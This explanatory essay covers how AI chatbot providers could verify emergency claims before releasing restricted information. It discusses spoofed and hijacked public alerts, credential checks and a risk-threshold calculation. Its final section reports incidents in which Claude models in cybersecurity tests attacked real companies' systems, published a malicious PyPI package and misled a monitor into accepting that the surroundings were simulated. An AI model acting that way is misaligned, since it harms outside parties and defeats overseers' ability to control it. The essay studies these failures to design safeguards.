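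US broadcasters must reject a CAP alert with an invalid signature but may still transmit one with no signature, so signatures don't yet close this gap. The FCC has proposed ending this exception. The objection is that a faulty signature check could delay or block a real warning, though only 23 of the 20,682 participants in the 2023 test reported problems with signatures. The older alerts, which stations relay as audio tones, are harder to secure because a signature could add 8.6 seconds, and the delay would probably grow with each station in the chain. An AI provider can avoid this difficulty by reading the signed feed and ignoring everything else.

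Phones have had a similar weakness. In *This is Your President Speaking* (2019), Gyuhong Lee and colleagues at the University of Colorado Boulder used commercially available radio equipment to imitate a cell tower and send fake presidential alerts to phones, which couldn't check who had sent them. They estimated that four portable one-watt transmitters could reach almost all of a 50,000-seat stadium, with a 90% success rate. A user who tells a chatbot "my phone says a missile is coming" may therefore be honestly mistaken.

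Other false alerts came through official channels. On 13 January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistook a drill for a real attack and warned the whole state of an incoming ballistic missile. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to phones. The sender was authorised and used the proper system, so a signature check would have passed the alert.

The United Arab Emirates had a similar failure on 26 June 2026. Its interior ministry sent three messages to people in Abu Dhabi and Dubai, according to The National's *Friday afternoon safety alerts due to 'technical malfunction', authorities say* (2026). CNA's *UAE apologises for 'incorrect' missile alerts* (2026) reports that the messages were false missile warnings caused by a technical error, and that the government apologised.

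Hackers can also take over official channels. That same month, a cyberattack on Brazil's civil defence service led to millions of false messages, some of which mentioned an alien invasion, according to Correio do Brasil's *Ataque Hacker à Defesa Civil* (2026). On 1 November, hackers used Ukraine's Air Alert app, which had 6.6 million active users in January, to send fake warnings of radiation, a chemical threat and street fighting in Kyiv. *Russian and Ukrainian hackers hijack emergency apps* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the warnings looked genuine and used the app's familiar voice. Hours later, a Ukrainian group did much the same to a Russian government app.

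The Kyiv alerts were in Russian, although Ukrainian law requires officials to use Ukrainian. The air force soon denied them on Telegram, and the sirens and other warning channels kept working, according to AsiaOne's *Hackers hit Ukraine and Russia's emergency apps, send fake nuclear alerts* (2026). A chatbot that relied on the app alone would have confirmed a nuclear alert, but it could have corrected itself quickly if it had also checked the air force's channel.

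How long a provider should wait for a second source depends on what it will do with the alert. A model should immediately pass on a single official alert telling people in Kyiv to take shelter, and name the source, because if the alert is false they lose only part of an evening. Relaxing a restriction on dangerous information requires more checking. If a chatbot's safeguards fell automatically whenever an alert arrived, the hackers who announced an alien invasion in Brazil could have switched them off. A provider that wants alerts to trigger such a change should require confirmation through a separate channel and have a person approve the change.

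### Who is asking

There are several ways to check a user's role and location. The speeds below are rough estimates.

| Check | How it works | Speed in an emergency | Main weaknesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Institutional account | An organisation enrols staff beforehand and manages their logins | Seconds | Thieves, shared passwords, former staff |
| Signed credential | An employer or licensing body issues a digital certificate, which the provider's software checks | Seconds | Somebody must issue, renew and cancel it; a thief can steal the device that holds it |
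| Call-back | The provider's staff phone the organisation | Minutes to hours | Busy or dead lines; too few staff |
| Location | Software compares the phone's position or internet address with the affected area | Seconds | Shows where a device is, not the user's job; easy to fake |

Most trusted access today relies on institutional accounts, which are probably the best choice for organisations that use AI every week. A signed credential would suit people who need help from several chatbot companies or move between employers. For example, a state nursing board could issue one that every chatbot company accepted, so a nurse wouldn't have to enrol with each company separately.

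Certificates typically last a year, however, according to the FCC, and renewing them requires internet access. TV Technology's *Digital Alert Systems Releases New Digital Certificate Bundle* describes one maker of alert equipment already having to tell customers to install new certificates by a deadline. A rural clinic whose certificate expired the day before a flood would lose access when it most needed it. A short grace period would be sensible for information on toxicity, but not for anything more dangerous.

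The login method also has to work when power or phone service fails. The FCC lists several alternatives to passwords for broadcasters, including codes from a printed list, one-time codes from a device, and secrets sent over a second channel. A code sent by text message won't arrive if the local phone towers are down. A printed list in a hospital safe needs no power, but anyone who photographs it can use the codes.

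Call-back requires no prior enrolment, so it is useful for a small fire department that has never heard of trusted access. The provider should look up the number itself instead of using one the requester provides, as the forged police requests showed. The fire department's switchboard may be overwhelmed during a fire, so a provider should keep call-back for a small number of serious requests.

Location is a poor test of whether someone should be given dangerous information. A would-be arsonist could have been among the people under Toledo's evacuation order, while the poison-centre nurse advising them might have been two hundred miles away. Location is useful for choosing the right safety advice, because it shows, for example, whether a shelter-in-place order covers the user's street. A provider can ask the user for it, since hardly anyone gains by lying about where they are when seeking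 such advice.

US states already have registries that check volunteer health workers' licences before a disaster, under a federal programme called ESAR-VHP. An AI provider could accept a credential from such a registry, but this would only help volunteers who had registered in advance.

### Whether the request serves the response

A verified nurse may still ask for something unrelated to nursing. In Boots's experiment, every AI agent had a genuine identity, but some asked for things they had no permission to have. Under FEMA's rules for emergency alerts, a county with a valid certificate can send only the types of alert approved for it, and only for approved areas. A provider could limit responders' access in the same way, by attaching a list of permitted subjects to each credential.

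A list of subjects can't settle every case, because the hazardous-materials officer and a saboteur may want the same temperature. The model can ask what decision the temperature is for. If the officer is deciding how far back to keep the crew, he may need only a safe distance, which is much less useful to a saboteur. If he needs the temperature itself, the provider can release it and log the reason for someone to review.

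### How sure is sure enough

A provider can never be certain that a request is genuine, so it needs a rule for how much doubt to accept. Let p be the chance that the request is genuine, B the benefit of answering if it is, and H the harm if it isn't. Answering has an expected benefit of p × B and an expected harm of (1 − p) × H. The expected benefit is greater than the expected harm when p exceeds H/(B + H), so the provider should answer only then.

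Suppose 10,000 people cite a flood when asking for a restricted detail, and only 200 of them need it. Then p, the share who need it, is 2%.

The provider first confirms that the flood is real. All 200 genuine requests and most of the false ones pass this check, because a liar can pick a real flood from the news. If 90% of the 9,800 false requests pass, 200 of the remaining 9,020 requests are genuine, and p rises only to 2.2%.

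Suppose the provider instead checks the user's role, with a check that passes 95% of genuine requests and 1% of false ones. That lets through 190 genuine requests and 98 false ones, so p is 190/288, or about 66%. Whether this is high enough depends on how harmful the detail is.

| Harm if false, compared with benefit if genuine | Threshold | No check (p = 2%) | After the role check (p = 66%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
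| Near zero | Near 0% | Release | Release |
| Half | 33% | Withhold | Release |
| Fifty times | 98% | Withhold | Withhold |

Advice on storing insulin belongs in the top row. A check there would prevent almost no harm and would turn away 10 of the 200 people with a genuine need. Toxicity data for a poison centre might belong in the middle row, where answering is justified only with a good identity check.

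To reach the bottom row's threshold, the check would have to pass the 190 genuine requests and no more than three of the 9,800 false ones. If the two checks fail independently, adding a second one of the same quality could achieve this. About 180 genuine requests and one false one would remain, which puts p above 99%. But if both checks rely on the same hospital email account, anyone who steals it passes both. For details that could help someone start a pandemic, the harm might be at least 10,000 times the benefit, which puts the threshold at 99.99% or higher. A company is unlikely to be able to run a check that reliable during an emergency.

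Attackers also respond to the policy. If news of the exception brought ten times as many false requests, the same role check would let through 980 of them, and p would fall to about 16%. In the middle row, the provider would then withhold. A provider should therefore re-estimate p after announcing an exception, for instance by investigating a random sample of requests.

Nobody can measure B and H precisely, so the rule is most useful when p is far from the threshold. It does at least make the provider consider the user's alternatives. US fire crews can already call CHEMTREC, a 24-hour chemical emergency line. If its specialists can give the officer the temperature within minutes, the chatbot adds little benefit and the threshold rises. The threshold falls if the figure is in a public safety data sheet, because an attacker then gains little from the chatbot.

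### Why the model shouldn't decide alone

Four incidents give some reason not to let a model judge from the evidence whether an emergency claim is true, even though that would be simpler. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of the incidents, in which Claude models broke into outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

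In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site where programmers get most Python software, and fifteen outside machines installed it. The model kept writing that its surroundings were a simulation, despite plenty of evidence that they were real. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence separately to other copies of the model, which classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified only about 1% as real. It could therefore interpret the evidence, but mostly failed to while pursuing its task.

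Stronger hints that the target was real changed what the model wrote more than what it did. When Anthropic replayed the moment before the model committed to its plan and added such hints, the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it still took actions outside the test about 45% of the time, roughly as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of replays.

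Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake by skipping the second check. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack because the company had the same name as the fictional target and was reachable from the test network. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

These results don't show how often a chatbot would believe a false emergency claim. The models doubted something true, and they did so during hacking tasks that lasted 10 to 34 hours, without their usual cyber safeguards. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Still, a model that has spent an hour helping a supposed rescue team could make a similar error by treating each odd request as a sign of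 how chaotic the disaster is.

A second AI model is an unreliable safeguard if it reads only the first model's account. One of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the PyPI incident because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the surroundings were simulated. A reviewer, human or AI, should therefore see the alert and the credential directly.

A provider should also give the model the results of its checks immediately before each sensitive answer, not just at the start of the conversation. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, the model stopped at once in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier.

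Ordinary software can verify the signature, the login and the list of permitted subjects, then give the model a plain statement, such as "Verified poison-centre account. Toxicity data permitted until 6 p.m." For the most dangerous subjects, a separate filter should block the answer unless that software has approved it, so that a user can't get it just by persuading the model. The model should be free to apply stricter limits than the software, but never looser ones. For example, it should refuse if someone using a verified poison-centre account asks how to make a toxin easier to spread.
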